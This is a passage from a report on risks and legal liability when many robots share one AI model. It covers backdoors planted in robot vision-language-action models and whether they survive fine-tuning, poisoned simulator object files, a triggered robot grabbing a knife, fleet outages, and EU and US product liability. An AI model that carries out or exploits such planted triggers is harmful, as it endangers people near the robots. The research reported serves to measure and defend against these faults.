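where N is the success rate of the normal model, T is that of the tampered one, and the subscripts show whether the trigger is present (1) or absent (0). For knocking objects over, the figures are (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%. The score is high when the trigger ruins the task and the model otherwise works normally. It does not mean that the arm did something harmful in 79% of attempts, and an arm that merely fails to knock over a bottle is not dangerous.

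The faults survived fine-tuning because they were in the parts of the model that handle images and language, which changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movement. When Zhou and colleagues planted a fault only in the parts that change most, clean fine-tuning erased nearly all of it, and the average score in the simulator fell from 95% to 11%. Faults planted with an older method scored 32%. Fine-tuning therefore gives some protection, but a robot maker can't count on it.

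Training on demonstrations can correct only the behavior they show. If no recording contains the trigger for a deliberately planted fault, the model does not learn to ignore it. The same applies to honest mistakes, so 400 recordings of a robot moving apples will not correct what the model does when a child reaches for one.

The two sets of results for π0.5 suggest that a fault is more likely to persist if it enters later in the chain. Few of the weaknesses in the model's backbone survived its full robot training. The planted fault was added after most of that training and had to survive only a customer's fine-tuning. A robot maker that uses GR00T N1.7 may thus be at greater risk from a mistake by NVIDIA than from one in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. But a patch and a backdoor are different kinds of fault, and neither experiment used GR00T. Zhou and colleagues also did not move a tampered model to a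 very different body, such as a humanoid, where fine-tuning might have to change the model much more.

Tampering can also spread between robots that share no weights. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) looks at the files that define an object's shape in a simulator, which developers often download ready-made. The researchers altered the files for a sugar box, a mustard bottle and a mug, then used them to train new control software from scratch for three different arms. On one arm, the OpenArm, the success rate fell by an average of 40 percentage points from about 72%. The altered files also worked in a second simulator. Two suppliers with separate models could therefore have the same fault if both had used the same altered files in training.

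### Why the accident may differ from robot to robot

The harm caused by an error in the model can depend heavily on the robot that carries it out. The controller described earlier turns the gap between a joint's target and its actual position into a push. Suppose a fault sets the target for a shoulder joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) beyond a person who is blocking the arm. The arm is at rest, so the braking term is zero and the push is K_p × 0.1. If the robot maker has set K_p at 50 newton-metres per radian, a hand 0.7 metres from the joint presses with about 7 newtons, the weight of about 0.7 kilograms. With K_p at 500, the same error makes the hand press with about 71 newtons. These figures leave out gravity and the force of the initial impact.

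Some robots' bodies will block a fault completely. A robot without a gripper can't close it too early, and a fault that appears only in the view from a wrist camera can't affect a robot without one. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) points out that differences in shape, controls and sensors often require entirely different strategies for the same task. So if the fault is a bad strategy, such as reaching across the space where a person stands, a robot with a different body may never use it.

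How a fault affects a robot also depends on the action module and its connection to the rest of the model. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut off either the image or the written instruction while a model was producing its movements, and ran 200 simulated attempts for each set of tasks. Without the image, π0.5 succeeded in at most 4% of attempts. Without the instruction, it still succeeded in at least 96% on three of the four sets and in 39% on the fourth. OpenVLA showed almost the reverse pattern, failing every time without the instruction but succeeding in between 1% and 44% of attempts without the image.

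π0.5 does use its instructions, because it combines them with the image at an earlier stage. But a defect that garbled the instruction at this last stage would stop OpenVLA from doing anything useful and leave π0.5 working on most tasks. In the first case the owner would notice at once. A robot that still moves smoothly towards the wrong object may be harder to spot, and Shi and colleagues found that both models often ignored small changes in the wording of an instruction.

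*TMT* (2026) demonstrates how much the danger of a fault depends on the objects within a robot's reach. A real robot with a planted fault was told to put a carrot in a pot. An eggplant on the table triggered the fault, and the robot instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. With no knife on the table, the same fault would have been a nuisance. This was a single demonstration and did not measure how often the fault would have this effect.

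Different models can also seem to have the same fault because they control the same robot body. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* reports tests of several models on the small SO-101 arm and separates failures to understand the task from failures to carry it out. Misunderstandings varied a good deal between models, and π0.5 had the fewest, but all of them had failures of execution. Some of those execution failures may come from the arm, since every model used the same one.

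Investigators may wrongly blame a shared model for a fault in one robot's setup. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns of a similar mistake with performance gains, which may be credited to a shared model but depend on calibration or control for a specific body. If one of two robots with identical weights hits a shelf, the model may be at fault, or a technician may have mounted the camera two degrees off. Investigators would need to run the same recorded images through both robots to find out.

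### A faulty update

An update is the quickest way for a fault to reach robots that were working well the day before. A newly trained version may be better on average but worse at one customer's job. The supplier may also have changed something that seems minor, such as the order in which the model must receive camera images.

A robot maker's own work gives less protection against faults in a new base model than against inherited ones, because the maker did that work on the old version. Physical Intelligence describes how customers improve a model in repeated rounds, using the failures in each round to decide what to record for the next. After several rounds, a customer knows a lot about one version. If the supplier then replaces the base model, the customer has to fine-tune again, and problems it had already fixed may return. The customer can still use its old recordings, but its test results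 may no longer apply.

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. A faulty update to a robot model would stop spreading in much the same way. It would not affect robots that were switched off or still running the older version. A supplier that hosts the model could restore the previous version for everyone, but it could not undo any accidents that had already happened. No supplier of a robot foundation model appears to have reported such a failure.

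Robots are also at risk while they wait for a needed update. In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, anyone within range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, because all four ran the same set-up software.

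No AI model failed in this case. NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, classes it as a cryptographic key written permanently into the software, a long-familiar mistake. The researchers' published example only made the robot restart. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Meanwhile, IEEE Spectrum reported, police in Nottinghamshire, UK, were testing a Go2.

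Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes an earlier case, in which a hidden connection to a cloud service in China, built into Unitree's older Go1, turned up on the networks of MIT, Princeton and two other universities. In September 2026, Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* reported another flaw in the G1 that could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth. Fixing one flaw in shared software does not make the rest of it safe, and the same is probably true of shared models.

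### An outage or delay in a hosted service

With hosted inference, robots can fail even when the model is working correctly. A power cut, a broken network link or an overloaded server can delay or block the model's replies, which affects every robot waiting for one.

A delay can be more dangerous than a complete outage, because the robot keeps moving using an old picture of its surroundings. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds, in which time someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 34 centimetres. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* links slow controllers to grippers that open too early or too late. A late release that only drops a sponge in a laboratory might drop a pan of oil in a restaurant.

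Stopping, the obvious response to an outage, is safer for some robots than for others. A kitchen arm can usually freeze where it is, but a humanoid needs active control to stay upright, and a wheel loader may have a full bucket in the air. Robotaxis are the largest fleets in which stopping during an outage has gone wrong.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile networks. Robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. The company said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), that its cars had got through 7,000 dark signals but that the blackout had produced a "concentrated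 spike" of requests. Cars stood waiting because the replies came late.

When the power failed in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars needed answers from the company, and it couldn't keep up. A request from one car is harmless, but hundreds at once caused a traffic jam. Part of the problem was that the driving software worked roughly as Waymo had designed it, so every car followed the same rule on the same evening. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, brought the cars back to their depots in groups, and planned an update to make them more decisive at dark junctions. The update would go to the whole fleet, which is efficient if the new rule is right. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should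 now require proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

A similar stoppage hit Wuhan in central China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100, many of them on the city's ring roads, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu gives at least 100. Police reported no injuries, but according to 凤凰网科技, some of the stopped robotaxis were hit by cars behind them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

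凤凰网科技 blames the stoppage on a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud, which triggered a built-in rule to stop on the spot. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The police reported only a system failure. Customer service told a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) that the network was at fault, but by early September Baidu still had not published the cause. If the report is right, the network or the cloud service failed, and the cars then followed a safety rule that was unsafe on a fast road. A draft Chinese standard, completed in June, would require automated cars to handle a lost connection with their own on-board systems.

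Waymo and Baidu each supply the driving system and run the service themselves, so neither stoppage shows one supplier's model failing in several makers' products. But robots can also depend on a distant service, and those with hosted inference could be worse off. A robotaxi has enough software on board to drive without help most of the time, whereas a robot that gets each second of movement from a server has no fallback unless its maker has added one.

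A central server can also keep working but accept commands from the wrong person. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to use a game controller to steer a Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), he extracted the token that proved ownership of that one machine, and DJI's servers accepted it as proof of ownership for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their live cameras. DJI fixed the flaw and promised a $30,000 reward, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), which also reports the company's statement that it had already found the problem in an internal review in late January.

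This was an ordinary mistake in server permissions, unrelated to the vacuums' navigation. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) still records it in a database of AI incidents because the vacuums use AI to navigate. Totals from such databases are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail. US officials also cited the case when they restricted new foreign-made robots, as K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains.

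### Losing access to the model

The fourth route is the loss of the supplier's service, which can happen without a technical fault. The supplier can run out of money, a government can forbid it to serve a country, or it can change the terms of its licence. The effect depends on what the robots still need from the supplier. Robots that use a hosted model need it for every movement, while those with their own copy may need only updates and a licence.

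Moxie, a small companion robot for children that cost about $800, depended on language models in the cloud for its conversations. In December 2024 its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. The robots would lose their main function although nothing in them was broken. The company later released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run a replacement server at home. The effects stayed within one product because Embodied both built the robot and ran its service. Kitchen robots, farm machines and a wheel loader could all stop in the same week if a supplier like Physical Intelligence closed its servers.

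The robot maker could still use recordings from its own robots to fine-tune another supplier's model. But with hosted inference, the fine-tuned weights are on the original supplier's servers, so the maker would have to train and test again from the beginning. Having an older open model such as π0.5 already adapted to the robot would shorten the interruption. A maker with no alternative may need months to replace the model, and its customers' robots wouldn't work in the meantime.

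A government can cut off access to a service as completely as a bankruptcy can. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the stoppage, and FintecDaily reported that it returned in August only in outlying districts, where some users still couldn't get a car. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months, so one company's failure could hold up its competitors too. A regulator that found a dangerous fault in a shared robot model would face the same choice on a larger scale, between leaving the fault in use and stopping every product that contains the model.

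A licence change affects robots more slowly, because the weights stay on the robot maker's computers. If NVIDIA revoked its licence for Cosmos-Reason2-2B, the backbone of GR00T N1.7, the robots would keep working, but their maker might lose the right to sell them with that model inside. The maker would then have to replace the backbone, which in practice means a new model and new tests.

Restrictions can also block repairs to robots that remain in use. K&L Gates explains that under the US measures, foreign-made robots with an existing authorisation may stay on the market, but a temporary waiver allows only certain changes to their software and firmware. Hardware changes need a separate waiver. A maker that discovered a fault in its model would have to check whether the correction qualified. If it didn't, robots already in homes and warehouses could keep running with a fault the maker knew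 how to fix.

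## Liability of model suppliers in the European Union

From 9 December 2026, a company that supplies the AI model in a robot can be strictly liable for an injury in the European Union under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not negligence. The 1985 directive it replaces also used strict liability, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under that directive, and the new one explicitly lists it.

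The original text applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and Council corrected this to "after 8 December". The old rules continue to apply to earlier products. A robot sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. A survey from about August by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October, while Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country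 misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

### An injury in a German kitchen

Suppose a company in Stuttgart starts selling a two-armed kitchen robot in March 2027. The robot runs a California supplier's model, which the company has fine-tuned on 400 recordings of people steering the arms. The robot reaches for a pan while its owner, wearing an oven glove, is holding the handle. The gripper closes on her hand, pulls, and breaks her wrist.

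A claim against the supplier depends on whether the EU's Product Liability Directive covers the model. Under the directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, but information is not. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Wagner, 2026), an expert opinion for the German parliament, concludes that product liability therefore does not cover a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice. A robot model's output is different because it goes straight to the motors, without anyone reading it and deciding whether to follow it.

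A set of weights probably counts as a component, even if the supplier objects that it is only a file of numbers and does nothing until other software runs it. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is built into a product or connected with it. A related difficulty exists under the EU's AI Act, where *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds no clear boundary between a model and a system.

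A supplier that hosts the model also provides a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Related services count as components too. An ordinary internet connection is not a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops, for example by letting go of a hot pan, can itself be defective, and its maker cannot blame the network.

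### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor performance alone is not enough, so a robot that folds shirts badly is not defective in this sense. A robot that mistakes a person's hand for a pan handle very probably is, because it could injure someone.

Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including moments of inattention and the behaviour of children, and any ability it has to learn after the sale. The European Parliament and Council add in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the articles) that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The supplier therefore gains little by arguing that nobody programmed the robot to grip a glove. A warning in the manual does not make an unsafe robot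 safe. However, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective, so a supplier can correct a fault without conceding liability.

One recital allows a court to find a product defective without examining that unit if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. This could matter a great deal for shared models, because two copies of the same weights are more alike than two appliances from the same factory. If a court in Munich had already found the Californian model defective in another company's robot, the householder could argue that her copy belongs to the same series. The supplier would answer that the robots are different and that each maker has fine-tuned its own version. In experiments with robot models, some weaknesses survived fine-tuning and others did not, which gives both sides some support.

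### Which losses the householder can claim

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data, with some exceptions for business use. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself. The table applies these rules to invented losses from the accident.

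| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | €7,000 | Yes; an insurer that has paid can take over this part of the claim |
| Lost earnings | €9,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €6,000 | Yes, because German law allows it |
| Phone used for work and private life | €800 | Yes |
| Camera used only for a photography business | €3,000 | No |
| Repair of the robot | €2,000 | No; this is a matter for the sales contract |

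The covered losses come to €22,800. If the phone's memory was destroyed, she could claim the cost of recovering her holiday pictures but not her work files, because the rule for data is stricter than the rule for objects. Privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive, so someone whose robot vacuum exposed its camera images to a stranger would have to claim under another law.

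Claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old system. Countries can also no longer cap a company's total liability. Germany had capped it at €85 million for injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, so a hundred claims of €1 million each from one faulty model would have exceeded the cap.

### Getting the evidence

Once the householder has sued and presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence they hold. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by allowing only redacted documents. It can also require a company to present technical evidence in a form she can understand.

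The duty applies to the parties to the case. With hosted inference, the supplier may hold the only complete record of what the robot's cameras captured that evening. The householder has good reason to sue both the supplier and the robot maker, because if she sues only the robot maker, she gets whatever it has, and any access to the supplier's records depends on national law.

The claimant still has to prove her case, but the directive gives her several presumptions, which the defendants can rebut. The court presumes a defect if a defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The European Parliament and Council give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. Wagner points out that the directive contradicts itself, because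 one article treats breaking a safety rule as a defect and another treats it only as grounds for presuming one. The EU's Court of Justice will have to settle this.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the case is so complex that, even after disclosure, the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect, she only has to show that the defect or effect is likely, and the court then presumes it. Machine learning is a listed example of such complexity, and she does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof difficult. The directive gives no percentage for "likely". Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the rule that countries must not be stricter or more lenient than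 the directive.

These presumptions help an injured owner more against the robot maker than against the model supplier. A kitchen robot that breaks its owner's wrist has malfunctioned about as obviously as an exploding bottle. But the fault could lie in the gripper's force sensor, and the supplier is liable only if its model was defective and made the robot defective.

Businesses objected to the rules on proof while Germany was preparing its law. DIHK's *Stellungnahme* (2026), from the German chambers of industry and commerce, asked parliament to preserve procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. According to Wagner, others complained that the reform as a whole would overburden companies, discourage innovation and feed a supposed litigation industry. Wagner replied that they should have objected in Brussels, because Germany has to implement the directive and cannot correct it. That is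 right about procedure but does not answer the complaint. To rebut a presumption, a defendant may have to show that a model with billions of parameters does not have a particular flaw, and a robot maker that rents a hosted model has neither the weights nor the training data it would need to show this.

The argument for the presumptions is that without them a victim would have a right to compensation but no practical way to use it. The householder cannot inspect the model, and a court that demanded a high probability of a defect would usually reject her claim. This argument seems convincing when applied to the supplier, which has the weights and the training data. It is less convincing for the robot maker, although that company, unlike the householder, chose the model and could have insisted on access to logs before signing.

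### Faults that arrive after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates, and it also covers components that the manufacturer allows someone else to supply.

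If the Californian supplier changes the hosted model in June and the accident happens in July, neither company can avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe in March. The robot maker agreed to let the supplier provide the model, so it is liable for the June update even if it never saw the change.

The directive creates no duty to issue updates, but a manufacturer also cannot use the defence if the product is defective because it lacks updates needed to keep it safe and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer is not responsible if an owner fails to install an update. If the householder had carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, the court could reduce her compensation, though with a hosted model she usually has nothing to install.

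Fine-tuning raises a harder problem for suppliers, because the definition of control also includes modifications that a manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A supplier that sells a model for fine-tuning has presumably consented to it. If the fault came from the robot maker's 400 recordings, the supplier would want to prove that its original model was sound, and the householder could reply that the supplier had authorised the change. Under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent, but a licence that expressly permits fine-tuning goes further. Courts have not yet had to decide the point.

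### Faults that nobody could have found

A company also escapes liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible anywhere, whatever the company itself knew. The knowledge that counts is what was accessible when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A supplier that still hosts a model in 2029 will therefore find it hard to rely on what was known in 2027.

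This defence applies only if nobody could have found the defect, so a supplier cannot rely on it just because the defect was expensive to find. No test can cover every scene a robot will meet, but researchers already know that a model can fail in situations missing from its training data, and anyone could have tested the robot with an oven glove. The supplier would have a better case if the failure needed a combination of conditions that no known method would have revealed.

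This defence seems unlikely to succeed in Germany, where Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer won with it. German courts allow it only for faults in design or instructions, not for manufacturing faults such as one badly made unit in a good series. A gap in the training data would probably count as a design fault, because every copy of the model has it, so the supplier could at least raise the defence. The supplier could not raise it if the same accident fell under Finnish law, which excludes the defence altogether.

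### When the supplier blames the robot

The supplier's most promising defence is available only to component makers. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the robot's own design, or the robot maker's instructions to the supplier, made the robot defective.

If the model moved the gripper to a reasonable place but the robot maker had set the motors to push ten times harder than necessary, the defect would lie in the robot's design. The same would be true if a factory technician had specified a camera position that hid the owner's hand. The robot maker's instructions would matter if it had ordered a custom version of the model and told the supplier to remove a pause before each grip because the pause made the robot look slow.

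The oven glove case is less clear. The robot maker's recordings never showed a person reaching for the same pan as the robot, and it added no sensor that would stop the gripper on contact with a hand. The supplier will argue that both were design choices. The householder will argue that the model was already unable to tell a gloved hand from a handle. If both are right, the directive's text does not settle whether the defect is "attributable" to the robot's design when the design was only part of the cause. The supplier has to prove the defence, which should favour the householder when the causes are this mixed. The directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability by pointing to what a third party did.

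The word "instructions" is also hard to apply to managed fine-tuning of the kind Physical Intelligence offers. The customer's recordings determine what the robot learns, so the supplier could call them instructions. The customer could reply that it only supplied examples and left the supplier to decide how to train on them. A supplier that expects this dispute would be wise to keep the recordings and the results of its tests of the model before fine-tuning.

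The supplier can also argue that its model was not defective. A bare motor is dangerous without a cover, yet nobody expects its manufacturer to supply one. If the documentation stated that the model must run behind a separate safety system, the supplier could claim that it delivered what a robot maker was entitled to expect. The rule that warnings cannot cure a defect weakens this argument but does not defeat it, because a robot maker, unlike a householder, can build the missing safeguard.

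### When the supplier drops out

The form of supply changes who is liable to the householder, even if the robot and the accident stay the same.

| Form of supply | Model supplier | Robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hosted inference | Liable if the model is defective, including after its own updates | Liable for the whole robot, including the supplier's updates |
| Commercially licensed weights | Liable if the version it delivered is defective; possibly also for later faults if it can still issue updates or agreed to the fine-tuning | Liable for the whole robot |
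| Free open weights, supplied outside commercial activity | Not liable under the directive | Liable alone |

In the third case, a university laboratory has published the weights under an open-source licence and the Stuttgart company has downloaded them. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects the laboratory but not the company that builds the software into a product and sells it. The householder can still claim her €22,800 from the robot maker. If it is insolvent, she has nobody else to sue under the directive, whereas in the first two cases she could also sue the supplier.

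Most well-known open robot models come from companies, and it is uncertain whether the exclusion for open software covers them. Publishing software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging a price and demanding more personal data than the software's security or compatibility requires. A free product can also be commercial, as when a company gives away goods in a sponsoring campaign. NVIDIA gives away GR00T and sells the chips that run it. Physical Intelligence published π0.5 and sells access to newer models. Januschewsky, who builds software and is not a lawyer, thinks the exclusion would probably not cover a free download from a business.

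The exclusion also requires that users can freely use, modify and redistribute the software, and that its source code is openly shared. GR00T's Apache licence grants those freedoms, although a court would still have to decide whether weights released without the training data are "open source" under the directive. NVIDIA's licence for Cosmos-Reason2-2B, GR00T's backbone, is less likely to qualify because the company can revoke it.

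The developer of a hidden base model is one more possible defendant. If the flaw in a GR00T robot came from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the robot maker would still be liable to the injured person. NVIDIA would also be liable if its release counted as commercial and a court treated GR00T as NVIDIA's own product with Qwen inside it. If the court instead decided that NVIDIA had modified Alibaba's product, NVIDIA could escape liability by proving that the flaw lay in a part it had not affected. This might be hard to prove because NVIDIA's training altered the base model's parameters.

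### Who imports a model?

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue it and also claim from companies inside the EU. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are both liable, if they exist. If there is neither, liability passes to a fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and dispatches the goods. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. According to EUbusiness, the aim is to ensure that a victim always has somebody within the EU to claim from.

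An importer is whoever first supplies a foreign product on the EU market in the course of business. This definition works well for a robot shipped from Shenzhen, but it is harder to apply to a model that a German engineer downloads or one that runs only on a server in California.

The Stuttgart company could count as the model's importer, because it sells the foreign model to German households inside its robots. This would not help the householder, because the company is already liable as the robot's manufacturer. It would be more useful if a European subsidiary or reseller that sells access to the model counted as an importer, because the householder would then have another defendant to sue.

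If the Californian supplier deals directly with European customers, it has arguably put the model on the EU market itself, so nobody else imported it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission reads the AI Act this way for models offered through an API. That interpretation does not bind courts in liability cases, but the liability law uses similar terms to the AI Act. A representative the supplier has appointed in the EU under other rules might then be liable. A download site or cloud provider is unlikely to be a fulfilment service provider, because the definition requires at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.

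In most cases the robot maker's liability fills this gap, but not if the robot maker is insolvent or the householder downloads and installs a foreign model herself. A robot maker does not consent to such an installation merely by making it possible. The householder could still claim that the robot should have had safeguards that work with any model. Otherwise she would have to pursue a company abroad, which is difficult for reasons that a later section explains. If the model's weights also fell under the open-source exclusion, she would have no claim against the supplier under the directive.

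### Dividing the bill

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the householder can demand the full €22,800 from any of them. She will probably choose the robot maker, which is in her own country and sold the robot under its own name. The maker can then try to recover some or all of the money from the model supplier under national law.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of an AI system should be liable when that layer fails. European law does something similar only in the second stage, when the companies settle liability between themselves. In the first stage, the robot maker compensates the householder for harm caused by a model it may have had no way to inspect, because the householder should not have to work out which layer failed.

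Companies can change by contract what they owe each other, but they cannot reduce what they owe the householder. The directive expressly allows a robot maker to waive its right of recourse against a small software maker. "Small" means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting partner and linked companies. The test applies to the supplier's size when it put the software on the market, so a start-up with 30 employees keeps this protection for that version after it has grown to 300. The European Parliament and Council justify the rule as support for innovation, and note that the injured person can still claim from the manufacturer of the finished product. If that manufacturer becomes insolvent, the injured person can still sue the small supplier, because the waiver binds only the two companies.

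NVIDIA and Alibaba are far too large to use this provision. National contract law determines whether a clause that protects a large supplier from recourse is valid.

### Negligence and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Businesses depend on national negligence law, which continues to apply alongside the directive. If the kitchen robot worked in a restaurant and destroyed a €12,000 oven, the restaurant could not claim under the directive, which excludes property used only for business. It could instead sue under section 823 of the German Civil Code, which covers damage to business property if the defendant was at fault. Wagner traces this branch of German law to a 1968 case about business property, in which a poultry farmer's chickens died after a vaccination.

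Wagner calls it absurd that the directive excludes property used only for business. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can rely on strict liability, but the owner of a delivery van used only for work cannot. France once extended its product liability law to business property, but the Court of Justice overturned the extension.

Section 823 does not normally cover lost income when nothing has been damaged. If an outage stops a restaurant's robots for a week, the restaurant would normally have to rely on its contracts to recover that income. The university laboratory, which the directive excludes, could still be liable to the householder for negligence. She would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by publishing weights it knew were dangerous around people.

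The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the directive would have given claimants access to documentation about high-risk AI systems. Wagner adds that it would have attached presumptions of causation to these access rights. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Wagner thinks the Commission was right to withdraw it.

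Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn proposal. At a debate in October 2026, socialists and Greens argued that AI companies should be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

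Kokalari's reply does not help someone who has to prove negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the AI Act gives access to a developer's internal documents only to the EU authorities, not to people who sue. For most householders injured by a commercial robot, the new product liability rules make up for much of what the Commission withdrew. But the restaurant with the ruined oven, and the householder who has only the laboratory left to sue, still have to find the evidence with whatever help national law gives them.

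## Liability of model suppliers in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no national product liability statute, so a claim against a model supplier depends mainly on one state's law. Many state courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding unless a court or legislature adopts it. It divides product defects into three kinds: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

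Suppose the accident with the oven glove happens in Memphis instead of Stuttgart. A Tennessee company built the kitchen robot, a supplier in Beijing trained the model, and the gripper breaks the owner's wrist.

### Three kinds of defect in a model

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. A cracked weld is an example. The closest equivalent in a model is a file that has been corrupted or tampered with, so that the robot receives different parameters from those the supplier meant to deliver.

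As in Germany, a gap in the training data looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect. Under the Restatement, the owner has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Although lawyers often call this strict liability, it is close to negligence, since she has to show what the supplier should have done differently. She could argue that nobody intended a model that grips gloved hands, so the model departs from its intended design. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because it would turn almost every error by a trained model into a manufacturing defect.

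Her third option is to argue that the supplier should have warned about the danger, for example by disclosing that the training data contained few gloved hands. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an organisation for insurance claims professionals, thinks failure to warn may be the most immediately usable claim over home robots. Buyers may not know, for instance, that a robot cannot reliably tell a child from an adult. The claim is weaker against a model supplier because the owner usually has to show that a warning would have prevented the accident. With a warning, the robot maker could have recorded more demonstrations or added a sensor, but the owner could have done little except keep her hands away.

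Stewart finds design claims awkward because a robot that keeps learning in the home has no fixed design to criticise. This is a smaller problem for the models described earlier, whose parameters change only when somebody retrains or replaces them. Each version has a fixed design to criticise, provided somebody has kept a copy and recorded which version was running.

### The component-parts rule

American courts developed a special rule for companies that supply only part of a machine. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court applied it to an accident on a partly robotic production line.

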